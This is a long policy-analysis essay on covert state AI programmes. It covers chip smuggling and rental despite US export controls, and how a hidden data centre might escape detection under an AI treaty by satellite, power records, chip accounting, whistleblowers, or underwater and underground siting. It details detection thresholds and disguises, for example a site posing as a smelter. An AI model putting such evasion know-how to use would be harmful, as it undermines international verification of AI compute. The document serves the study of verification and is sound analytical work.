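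A Chinese AI programme would also find it harder to replace lost equipment. Miners who abandoned their machines could legally order new ones, but US export controls may force the programme to smuggle or rent chips. It would also need researchers and engineers, whose skills are much rarer than those of a mine's technicians, some of whom got technical help from the pools. In CoinGeek's *Poolin bankrupt, Core Scientific pays $42M to end Proto deal*, Fred Thiel, who heads the American mining company MARA, says AI data centres cost significantly more to set up than mines. However, companies are now converting mines into AI data centres and have announced more than $70 billion in contracts for such work. This gives AI operators more sites with land and a power connection, though each needs expensive work before it can house AI chips.

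The six-month recovery was also that of the whole network, which had thousands of separate owners. A covert AI programme has one sponsor and could not publicly seek a host, as the miners who moved abroad openly could. After losing a site, it may fare more like the medium-sized Chinese mining firms, which were too large to hide easily and could not afford to leave.

The comparison applies most directly to electricity. Luxor's figures for machine efficiency, roughly 15 to 25 joules per trillion guesses, imply that mining in China used between 1.7 and 2.9 gigawatts in mid-2026. This is 14 to 24 times the 120 megawatts that 100,000 H100s would need. Ben's smaller site had enough power for 5,000 H100s. China has therefore failed to eliminate an illegal load much bigger than a large covert AI programme would need, even though the state controls the grid and the internet providers. But officials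 seem to have tolerated some of that load, and it is spread over a vast number of sites, whereas a single 120-megawatt site would be far easier to notice.

The search for miners also relied on power companies to report them, which the owner of Ben's plant was unwilling to do. A government that runs a covert AI programme can order its utilities not to report it. Venezuela already treats miners differently depending on who owns them. It reaffirmed a total ban on mining in May 2026, but its hashrate still rose from about 5 to 6 EH/s. The state owns most Venezuelan mining, according to a specialist quoted by Philpot, and the crackdown targets private miners who draw power from the residential grid.

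## AI chips smuggled or rented in spite of US export controls

Since October 2022 it has been illegal to ship the most advanced AI chips to China without a US licence, so a Chinese AI company that lost its Nvidia chips could not simply order more. Chinese companies have still gained access to these chips, either by smuggling them through intermediaries who claim to be buying for someone else or by renting them in data centres abroad. Smuggling breaks US law, but renting was mostly legal until November 2026. These two routes are the best available evidence of how easily a covert AI programme could replace hardware after losing a site.

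### The controls since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the controls and has changed them often. In 2023 it tightened them, partly to stop Chinese companies from ordering through foreign affiliates, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. Nvidia designed a weaker chip for China, the H20. BIS restricted the H20 in April 2025 but relented in July. China then restricted imports of the chip.

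The H200 is a more powerful chip, and until January 2026 BIS presumed it would refuse any application to export one to China. It now considers applications case by case, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The BIS rule requires an outside laboratory to test every shipment, and the applicant must list remote users from China and seven other places. By April no H200 had reached China under the new policy, because the two governments disagreed about the terms. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200 and B300, have never been legal to ship to China without a licence.

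A decision in May 2025 not to enforce a separate rule on worldwide chip sales created further confusion. A year later, BIS (2026) reminded exporters that they still needed a licence to supply a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary. Quartz (2026) reported concern that subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia had bought Blackwell chips in the meantime.

American investigators have little power inside China, where selling controlled chips is legal. They can prosecute people who move chips out of other countries, but they cannot search the data centres where the chips end up.

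### How many chips smugglers have moved

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, which would be about a third of the country's AI compute. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate excludes rented chips because they never enter China.

Epoch worked towards this number from both ends of the trade. At the export end, it collected indictments and press investigations covering about 282,000 H100-equivalents. The calculation, in simplified form, is:

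total smuggled = chips in known cases × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling that comes to light

Suppose 150,000 of the chips in the known cases reached China. If a quarter of all smuggling is detected, the total is 600,000 chips. The total would be 1.5 million if a tenth is detected, and under 190,000 if four fifths is. Epoch used a quarter as its middle value, influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and got a median of 530,000.

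To estimate the number of smuggled chips from the Chinese side of the trade, Epoch multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. It assumed that China probably had between 38 and 150 dealers in 2024, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year, and added an allowance for chips that buyers import without a dealer. The median estimate was 700,000 chips.

The two results overlap, but both rely on some of the same reported sales. Epoch also took the dealer method from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The newsletter ChinaTalk had already used the think tank's figures for its own estimate of 452,000. The rough agreement among these estimates is therefore weak confirmation. The detection rate is a bigger problem, because nobody has measured it. Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for 252,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in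 the known cases, and no court has ruled on how many chips either company diverted.

Trade statistics provide a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. If the $3.2 billion difference was all AI servers, at the same price per unit of compute as in the Supermicro case, it would amount to about 180,000 H100-equivalents through Malaysia alone, which is more than a quarter of the median estimate.

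Epoch estimates that about 480,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China in 2025. At that rate, four days of smuggling would replace the chips at a site with 5,000 H100s. Replacing 100,000 would take all the chips smuggled in over 11 weeks, and the programme would have to outbid every other buyer in China.

### Three investigations

The table compares three investigations using Epoch's figures for the chips involved. The percentages are shares of its median estimate of 660,000.

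| Case | H100-equivalents allegedly diverted | Share of estimated total | Chips seized | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hao Global | 1,776 | 0.3% | Perhaps 2,000 | Owner pleaded guilty; other groups kept trading |
| Supermicro | About 141,000 | 21% | None announced | Prices rose and buyers turned to older chips |
| Megaspeed | About 111,000 | 17% | None announced | Nvidia stopped sales; restricted chips still reached a linked site |

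Alan Hao Hsu, the owner of a Houston company called Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025. He and others had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, according to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. The government seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash, equal to almost a third of the scheme's value. Even if all of that had been chips, at $25,000 each (the price implied by similar cases on Epoch's list) it would have amounted to only about 2,000 chips, or about 0.3% of the estimated national total.

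Prosecutors also charged two men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, in connection with the scheme. They allege that after federal agents detained some equipment, Yuan led discussions about what story to tell to get it released and agreed to help handle another export. If so, the group treated the loss as a setback to work around, much as the Montreal traffickers did. Police had arrested both men by the time the case became public in December 2025.

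That probably ended the network, but it was not the only one. The US Department of Justice alleges in *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* that three people tried to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips in California and send them through Thailand. Some buyers need very few chips. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026.

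Changes in the law can also affect smugglers' business. On the day the Justice Department announced the Houston case, Donald Trump said he would allow selected Chinese customers to buy H200s (Savov, *US detains two for allegedly smuggling $160 mn Nvidia AI chips*). Epoch thinks grey-market demand fell for a while in 2025 when the United States lifted its restrictions on the H20.

### Supermicro and the price of replacement chips

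In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people associated with Supermicro, an American server maker: its co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker, Ting-Wei Sun. They allegedly arranged for an unnamed company in South-East Asia to order about $2.5 billion of servers and send most of them on to China. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* says that $510 million worth went there in a few weeks in spring 2025. Epoch considers it possible that only half of the total was diverted, which would reduce the case's share of the estimated flow from 21% to about 11%.

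The defendants allegedly showed Supermicro's auditors, and later US officials, thousands of non-working replicas in place of the missing servers. Months after the real servers had left, an inspector who only counted the machines could have concluded that nothing was wrong. Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The charges against the other two defendants remain allegations.

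Supermicro dismissed Sun and cut ties with the others. It also appointed an acting head of compliance, and its independent directors began an investigation, as *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) describes. The alleged front company had provided 5% of Supermicro's revenue from 2024 to 2025, according to The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026), but Supermicro said the case had not affected its operations. Most of its revenue came from other customers, so it could keep operating without one customer and a few people, unlike an intermediary set up only to supply one covert programme.

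The price of an Nvidia B300 server, which holds eight chips, rose in China from about 4 million yuan in late 2025 to about 7 million yuan ($1 million) by April 2026, compared with $550,000 in the United States. The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China* reports that supply had dried up after the Supermicro prosecution. Some companies rented servers instead, and many avoided owning Nvidia hardware in case it exposed them to US sanctions. By June, servers with five-year-old A100 chips had tripled in price and buyers were adapting gaming chips for AI work, according to James (2026), *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*.

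Prices continued to rise. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reports offers of up to $3.4 million per server in November, five to six times the US price. A week later, the Taiwanese news report *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026) put the price at $3 million but said dealers in Shenzhen had run out. Both reports may be right, since a dealer can quote a price without having a server to sell.

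Demand was growing as well, so these prices cannot show exactly how much supply fell. Several Chinese developers said that use of their models had risen as much as six- or sevenfold between December 2025 and March 2026. But the prices do give an idea of the cost of rebuilding a lost site. If a B300 does the work of about 2.5 H100s, as Epoch's figures for the B200 imply, a programme would need 250 servers to replace 5,000 H100s. They would cost about $140 million at the US price, $250 million at the Chinese price in April and $750 million at the price in December. A government might pay that, but many companies would give up or make do with older chips.

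### Megaspeed and the Shanghai data centre

The Justice Department is investigating Megaspeed, the company whose server racks Indonesian police found empty. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and has not been charged. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 of them at the company's sites. Epoch based its figure on the other 50,000, but allowed that none of them may have gone to China.

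MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that the Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and checked a Megaspeed site in June 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to the company that month, but the department did not add it to the Entity List, which names companies that need US approval to receive American technology, until 23 November 2026. By then, the government was under pressure to act.

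The department blacklisted six linked companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand at the same time as Megaspeed, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). This makes it harder for Megaspeed to order through an affiliate. Malaysia said it would tell its data centres not to host or serve any of the seven companies, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. One of the seven is a unit of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, which calls its listing a mistake.

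Later in November, Bloomberg reported that two Chinese companies had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang. US officials suspect Huang of spying for China. The Chinese government calls the suspicion groundless, and Megaspeed says she left the company in August 2025. One of the two Chinese companies, Shanghai Shuoyao, had pledged the GB300 rack that Bloomberg traced to Gigabyte in Taiwan. The other, Shanghai Kezhan, described a GB200 server in documents for a 90 million yuan loan. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, Kezhan's lender belonged to a Shanghai government agency, so at least one part of the local government was financing restricted hardware.

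Nobody has publicly established how the rack got to Shanghai, who first bought it or when it left Taiwan. Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed sent it. Shanghai Shuoyao says it provides services to Megaspeed but calls this ordinary commercial cooperation. The rack contains the same generation of chip as the B300 server, which Nvidia and its partners began shipping in September 2025, so the rack very probably left the factory after Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed. If so, ending those sales did not stop Blackwell chips from reaching the site.

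The exposure of the Shanghai site did not lead to a raid, and the United States could do little to close it directly. Local media say the site could eventually hold 800,000 servers. The restricted machines in the loan documents are a tiny fraction of that number, although the documents cover only equipment offered as security.

### Renting and the rule of November 2026

A company in Beijing can rent chips in Malaysia, send its data there over the internet and download the trained model, without moving any hardware across a border. The investment firm Natixis estimates that chips rented abroad provide 23% of China's computing power in 2026, and that South-East Asia hosts about two thirds of this rented capacity, according to The Business Times' *US chip controls to hit Asean data centre boom*. Natixis also estimates that Chinese companies own or rent 32% of the data centre capacity operating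 in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. The share would be 63% if every unidentified tenant were Chinese.

A prosecution removes one group of smugglers, but the BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers the entire rental channel. Suppliers need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 750 H100s. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), data centres that share work are counted together, and access through an intermediary also counts. The rule can also apply to chips installed long ago if the data centre starts renting them to a Chinese customer.

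Suppliers must ask who a data centre's customers are and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains. Operators that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold must get permission by 17 February 2027 to keep doing so. The rule also requires licences for most chip shipments to Brazil and the four South-East Asian countries in Natixis's study. It exempts recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

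A Chinese programme that wanted 100,000 H100s would need more than 130 rentals, each just under the threshold, and could not legally link them for a single training run. It might still evade the rule by hiding who owned it, since the rule depends on data centres identifying their customers. But data centres have more reason to cooperate than smugglers do, because they need new American chips and can rent their existing ones to someone else.

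### Early effects

Moonshot, a Beijing AI company, has released a major model about every six months. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* quotes an unnamed person with knowledge of Moonshot's operations, who said the company expects that interval to grow to 12 months or longer if it loses all its overseas computing power. The person also said that capacity in China could not make up the difference, and that Moonshot's next flagship model might not appear until mid-2027. The company would still have its staff, code and existing model weights, so it could keep improving and selling those models while it looked for somewhere to train the next one.

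Moonshot has already looked for alternatives. It reportedly dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre and has tried harder to rent chips in Europe. The rule applies worldwide, so moving to Europe would not by itself avoid it. Moonshot also plans to ask Chinese chipmakers whether it can train on their processors.

Another Chinese developer, Zhipu, fell behind schedule with its flagship model in November. Reuters' sources say this is partly because American companies have become better at preventing distillation, in which rivals train on their models' answers. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026) that measures against distillation mainly slow updates to existing models, whereas losing rented chips affects the big training runs behind new ones. If so, the rule's main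 effect should become visible only in 2027.

Suppliers reacted within days. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four South-East Asian countries, according to the Financial Times. Data centres in Asia that had expected Chinese tenants began offering their capacity to American customers, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. On one index, the rent for a B300 chip fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. Inside China, B300 rents rose by nearly 10% from mid-November. Chinese customers losing access to chips abroad would produce this pattern, but the fall outside China began in October, before BIS announced the rule, so the rule can explain only part of that fall.

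### Chinese chips as a replacement

Opponents of export controls argue that the controls push Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, which eventually makes the controls useless. There is some evidence for the first claim. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have begun moving their 2027 hardware budgets to domestic suppliers, according to Reuters, and Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems that use its processors. Chan expects the gap between Chinese and leading American models to widen in the near term, but thinks the switch to domestic chips could make Chinese developers less vulnerable in the long run.

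A larger budget does not immediately produce more chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that its share could fall to about 1% by 2028 without foreign memory chips. Controls on chipmaking equipment also make expanding production more expensive for China. Software for Chinese chips is also less reliable, and Epoch's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep choosing Western chips when they can get them. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows the industry, told VOA that 2027 will be critical in showing whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs.

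These limits matter more to China's AI industry than they would to one covert programme. Epoch's figures imply that the world had roughly 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If Nvidia made another 10 million in a year and Huawei made 3% as many, Huawei would make 300,000. A government that gave a secret project first claim on those chips could replace 100,000 H100-equivalents without smuggling chips or using a foreign data centre. The Huawei chips also would not appear in Nvidia's sales records, which American investigators requested when investigating Megaspeed.

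## A large AI data centre hidden from an international agreement

Writers on AI treaties often discuss a state that signs a limit on AI, opens most of its data centres to inspectors and keeps one secret. Suppose the hidden site holds 100,000 H100-equivalents. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI's GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25 operations to train. At half their rated speed, 100,000 H100s could perform that many in about 15 days, and 10,000 could do it in five months. Once the site was working, inspectors would therefore have very little time to find it and stop such a run.

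### Satellite images

Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, and a large data centre usually needs outdoor equipment to remove it. Epoch AI catalogues AI data centres using satellite images and public documents. It looks for a combination of cooling units with fans on top, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation. It can also estimate a site's power from the size and number of the fans. At a Google site in Omaha, its estimate for seven cooling towers almost exactly matched the capacity given in a permit.

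Koopmanschap and Barten explain how these signs fade as a site gets smaller:

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | How unusual it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very: the building needs only about 2,000 square metres, and just 3% of US commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Not very: hospitals, hotels and supermarkets use them too |
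| 100 | 0.1 MW | Packaged air conditioning | Not at all: 43% of US commercial buildings have it, and the whole site fits in a 12-metre container |

They conclude that sites above about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 megawatts, are mostly detectable if nobody conceals them. They cannot rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think a site of 100,000 would be difficult to hide.

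The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single test. In 2025 Joshua Clymer published a program that tries to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every data centre in his sample above 10 megawatts and missed the only four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. The sample had nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the program's limit could be anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that more effort might reveal smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have better methods than public researchers. The sites in the test were presumably not disguised, so the test provides little evidence about whether the program could find a data centre that a state was trying to hide.

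Finding a data centre in a large country is also much harder than recognising one in a picture. Epoch usually starts with a company announcement, a news report or a permit. For example, after The New York Times reported that Amazon had data centres in Mississippi, Epoch found a group of them by searching the right county and comparing what it saw with an Amazon site in Indiana. A secret programme would announce nothing, and its own government would control the permits.

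Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) reports that the sites in its catalogue had 15% of the world's AI computing power. Thirteen large American sites had about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents that manufacturers had delivered worldwide. Koopmanschap and Barten instead write that the sites Epoch identified housed 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. By 3 December 2026 the catalogue covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing power, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%.

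Neither figure is a detection rate, because Epoch chooses which sites to cover and concentrates on large, recent ones, mostly in the United States. Epoch also warns that it may be missing many sites below 100 megawatts, ten times the limit from Clymer's test. Some larger sites also lack the usual signs, even though nobody meant to hide them. Amazon's standard building has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. A state could copy this design for now, but Epoch expects it to become less practical as chips produce more heat in less space.

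Baker and colleagues therefore seem right to treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* likewise recommends using them alongside other tools.

### Electricity use

A data centre draws power steadily day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. A utility would notice a steady load of 10 megawatts but could not tell from its size what it was for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate, probably too low, of 335 to 1,325 data centres above that size worldwide. Smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and Bitcoin mines also run around the clock. The US government has identified 137 Bitcoin mines in the United States, with an average capacity of 75 megawatts. A site with 100,000 H100s needs 100 to 150 megawatts, depending on how much supporting equipment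 the estimate includes, so its power use could look like that of a large Bitcoin mine.

Foreign inspectors would also need the utility's records, which the state hiding the site could withhold or falsify. China has failed to eliminate illegal Bitcoin mining even with full access to its own grid. A programme could also generate its own power, which Koopmanschap and Barten consider relatively straightforward at any scale. I am less sure of this for a 100-megawatt site, because a power station of that size needs a fuel supply and is visible from above.

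Koopmanschap and Barten treat satellite images and electricity records as independent checks, since a building that looks ordinary may still use a suspicious amount of power. These checks would catch a careless operator, but a state that disguised its data centre as a smelter could defeat both, because people expect a smelter to be large and hot and to use a lot of electricity.

### Chip records

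Inspectors could also start from the factories, listing every advanced chip ever made, subtracting the ones they can locate and looking for the rest. Public sources do not tie 4.5 million chips to a particular owner. About 1.12 million of these are somewhere in China, and the other 3.36 million belong to small companies and unknown buyers. Further tracing would still miss about a million chips, which Koopmanschap and Barten take as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

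That is still ten times the size of the hypothetical site. To notice 100,000 missing chips by counting alone, inspectors would have to account for the world's stock to within about half a percent. Owners could undermine the count by claiming that missing chips had broken and been scrapped. Sales records show who bought the chips but not where they are, and buyers can fake an inventory, as the replica servers in the Supermicro case show. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought enough chips into China by the end of 2025 to fill six such sites.

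Counting chips would become easier once an agreement was in force. So few companies make advanced chips and their components that inspectors could follow new chips from the factory to a declared data centre. Any chips still missing would then be ones hidden before the agreement took effect. This gives a state that intends to cheat a strong reason to start diverting chips before it signs.

### Intelligence and inspections

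Western governments knew about Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow two years before it began enriching uranium, but a secret AI project would give their intelligence agencies less to look for. Scher (2026) points out in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that chips and data centres are the only inputs to AI research with a notable physical footprint. Intercepting a site's communications might reveal little, since the heaviest traffic in a training run stays inside the building and the operators can disconnect that network from the internet. Seismic sensors can pick up vibrations from underground cooling equipment, but someone has to place them nearby, so they are useful for confirming a suspicion about a site but not for searching a whole country.

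Following people and money may work better. Scher suggests watching for unusual hiring and chip rentals, interviewing researchers, and running sting operations in which investigators pose as recruiters for an illegal project. Baker and colleagues also see a role for interviews and intelligence, but say it is unclear how effective either would be. Interviews are less useful when people lie well, and other countries may struggle to check one government's secret evidence.

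An agreement could let inspectors follow up such evidence with a challenge inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets any member demand one at any facility in another member state, which may not refuse. No member has ever done so, which means the convention provides no record of how a government would react if inspectors asked to enter a secret site it badly wanted to keep. In Iraq in 1991, however, guards kept inspectors waiting outside a camp for three days while the equipment was removed.

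Clearing out a large data centre would take much longer. Its 100,000 chips would fill nearly 1,400 racks weighing about 2,000 tonnes in total. The operators could wipe disks and send staff home within hours, but this would not hide the violation if the agreement required states to declare all large clusters. Inspectors would only have to find the chips, not prove what they had been used for.

### Whistleblowers

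Even a hidden data centre needs people to build and run it. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examined 30 whistleblowers picked at random from public lists of notable cases between 1978 and 2020. At least 90% worked for the organisation they exposed, and about 80% of these insiders were mid-level employees or executives. At least 87% appear to have acted partly for moral reasons. Money played a part in 27% of cases, even though rewards were rarely available. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, and four received death threats.

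At least two thirds of them made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, but half of all first reports stayed inside the organisation. In the 19 cases of continuing wrongdoing with a known end date, the wrongdoing lasted for a median of three years and an average of about seven. A training run the size of GPT-5's would take far less time than that.

The sample probably makes whistleblowing look more effective than it is, because it includes only people whose reports succeeded. It is also mostly American, and most of the organisations had over 10,000 employees. Workers at a secret military site in an authoritarian state would face much greater danger, and their employer would probably have chosen them for their loyalty. If 300 people knew about the site, the yearly chance of exposure would be about 7% at the highest leak rate that Grimes took from past scandals and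 about 0.1% at the lowest, which is too wide a range to plan around.

Beri and Baker recommend paying informants a share of any penalty, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. That programme pays 10–30% and has awarded more than $2 billion since 2010, according to Scher. But a state that breaks a treaty may never pay a fine, so the other members would probably have to fund the reward. Scher also suggests asylum for a whistleblower's whole family, which may matter more than money to someone who fears for their safety.

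Whistleblowers may also become rarer as AI systems take over more of the research. Scher thinks AI systems could be doing a substantial share of it, perhaps all, by the time an agreement takes effect. A secret project would then need fewer human researchers, though it would still need some people to maintain the machines.

### Underwater and underground sites

A state could avoid visible cooling equipment by putting its data centre on the seabed. Microsoft tested a small seabed data centre off Orkney, sinking 864 servers in 2018 and raising them two years later. Fewer than 1% had failed, about an eighth of the rate on land. The Chinese company Highlander now runs commercial modules off Hainan, each with about 400 servers.

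*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* considers how a state could build an underwater site for 100,000 H100-equivalents. The site would need 150 to 200 megawatts and about 75 to 100 steel pods, spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares of seabed. Existing undersea cables can carry that much power, and seawater would cool the pods.

Repairs would be the main problem for an underwater site. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a site with 100,000 chips would have one about every half hour. Technicians on land can clean an optical cable or reseat a connector, but a sealed pod has to be brought to the surface first. A state could install many spares instead, but this would take considerable money and time.

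Whether a satellite could detect the heat depends mainly on how much water carries it away. The paper estimates the rise in surface temperature as:

temperature rise = heat output ÷ (heat capacity of water × current speed × width of site × depth of mixing)

A site 100 metres wide that releases 200 megawatts of heat into the sea would warm the water by about 0.3°C, assuming a current of 0.17 metres per second and mixing to a depth of 10 metres. That is no more than the sea's natural variation, and coastal currents are usually faster, which would reduce the warming further. In a calm lake, a 150-megawatt site could warm the surface by 0.7°C to 2.4°C, so a lake or sheltered inlet would be a poor hiding place.

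The pods' transformers would also hum at 100 or 120 hertz. A floating microphone might detect them from 5 to 20 kilometres away, but it would usually have to be inside the state's territorial waters, which extend 22 kilometres from the coast. Wind farms, ships and pumping stations make much the same sound.

Investigators would have a better chance of finding the site while the state was building it. Only about 60 ships in the world can lay undersea cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle power cables of the right size. Investigators can use satellites to track these ships and watch the shipyards able to make large pressure vessels. Frequent repair trips could also reveal the site later.

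The paper concludes that a cheat would more likely choose a mine or an ordinary industrial building, because technicians could reach the machines easily and lorries could bring equipment without attracting much attention. Iran's tunnels show how hard such a site would be to investigate. Satellite images can reveal that a state is digging, but images of Pickaxe Mountain and Behjatabad have not established what the tunnels there are for.

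### How much compute a state could hide

The AI Futures Project estimates that, before a deal with the United States like the one in Plan A, China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (80% confidence) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of cheating. The median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents. These figures assume that China starts a year before the deal and that both governments act competently. They do not account for the chance that someone finds the chips later. They come from the AI Futures Project's supplement on covert projects, as quoted in a reader's comment on its *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*.

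One branch of the scenario assumes a smaller covert project, with about 500,000 H100-equivalents when the world has 200 million. About half of the world's total is used for AI research and development, so the covert project has about one two-hundredth of the research compute available to everyone else.

The project's main concern is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems that do AI research improve so quickly that they soon far surpass humans. It estimates that a tenfold cut in research compute would make this process six times slower, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8 times. If the same relationship holds for larger gaps, then:

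slowdown = 6^log₁₀(R)

If the covert project has 200 times less compute (R = 200), the slowdown is about 62 times, or between 18 and 120 times using the ends of the range. An explosion that would take two months with the world's research compute would take the covert project about ten years. Astral Codex Ten reports the project's own estimate of more than a decade for a state that hides 1.5% of the world's compute.

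If this is right, it matters less that whistleblowers are slow. They would probably come forward too late to stop a single training run, but they and intelligence agencies would have many more chances to expose a secret that has to last for ten years.

The estimate depends on its assumptions, and the AI Futures Project says that it remains very uncertain and that members of its team had different intuitions about covert projects. Much of the uncertainty concerns how fast software is improving. A covert project could also copy better algorithms from outside, which is why Plan A restricts research on algorithms while letting the legal stock of chips grow. One reader objected that 1.5 million H100-equivalents is an enormous amount in absolute terms, since by some estimates a single H100 performs as many operations per second as a human brain. The objection has some force, because a project with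 a small share of the world's compute may be behind its rivals and still be dangerous. The same 100,000 chips would also give a cheat a far greater advantage if everyone else had dismantled theirs.

Rahman argues that nobody can hide a frontier-scale data centre because it uses too much power and space. Rahman's main worry is training split among many small sites. This view conflicts less with the other estimates than it first appears, because "frontier-scale" now means something much larger than the hypothetical site. According to Epoch AI, the largest data centre by compute, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1.1 million H100-equivalents and draws 946 megawatts. A site of that size would be extremely hard to disguise, whereas Koopmanschap and Barten's doubts concern sites at most a tenth as large.

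The AI Futures Project's median of 1.5 million is larger than Colossus 2, but it counts diverted chips, which need not all be running in one place. Chips in a warehouse use no electricity and need no cooling, so it is easier to leave a million chips out of the records than to run them in one building without anyone noticing. A state that wants to use all of its hidden chips has to accept a greater risk of discovery or divide them among several sites.

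### What discovery would remove and reveal

Losing the hypothetical site would hurt a programme much more if the site held most of the programme's chips. Suppose the programme has 500,000 H100-equivalents and expects to reach its goal in ten years. The AI Futures Project estimates that losing 100,000 of them would increase that time to about 12 years, while losing 400,000 would increase it to 35. In either case, the programme would keep any weights and algorithms it had copied elsewhere. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* says the United States could make such copies before an enemy destroyed its data centres.

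The chips would give investigators good evidence about how the programme obtained them. Serial numbers could lead to the original buyer, whose other orders might account for more of the missing stock. Purchase records and the building's design could help investigators look for similar sites, much as Tarmiya's layout helped analysts recognise Ash Sharqat. Network logs might show whether the operators had sent a copy of a model elsewhere, unless they had wiped the logs.

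How investigators found the site would affect what they could find next. If they had recognised an unusual cooling system in satellite images, they could search for the same system across the country, but if a technician had reported the site, that person might know nothing about any others. Announcing how they found the site would warn the operators of any remaining sites, who could then change their habits, as Chinese Bitcoin miners apparently did in 2021.

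The discovery would also make a second site seem more likely. Suppose inspectors had thought there was a 10% chance that the state was cheating, and a 50% chance that a cheating state would have a second site. Before the discovery, they would have put the chance of a second site at 5%. Afterwards, they should put it at about 50%, even if nothing in the building pointed to another. And if a million chips had been missing from the records and the first site held 100,000 of them, 900,000 would still be missing.

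## AI training split among many small sites

A programme that fears losing one large site could divide its chips among hundreds of small ones. A node of 16 H100s draws only about 19 kilowatts, far too little to stand out in satellite images or electricity records, and losing one would do the programme little harm. Until recently this was impractical, because chips that train a model together exchange so much data that they normally have to be in the same building. Newer methods need far less communication, and by early 2026 people who did not need to trust one another had trained a 72-billion-parameter model over ordinary internet connections.

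### Why training normally happens in one place

During training, each chip processes a different batch of text and calculates how each of the model's weights should change to improve its predictions. These proposed changes form a gradient, which contains one number for each weight. The chips average their gradients and apply the same update, so they begin the next step with identical copies of the model. A large run takes hundreds of thousands of steps.

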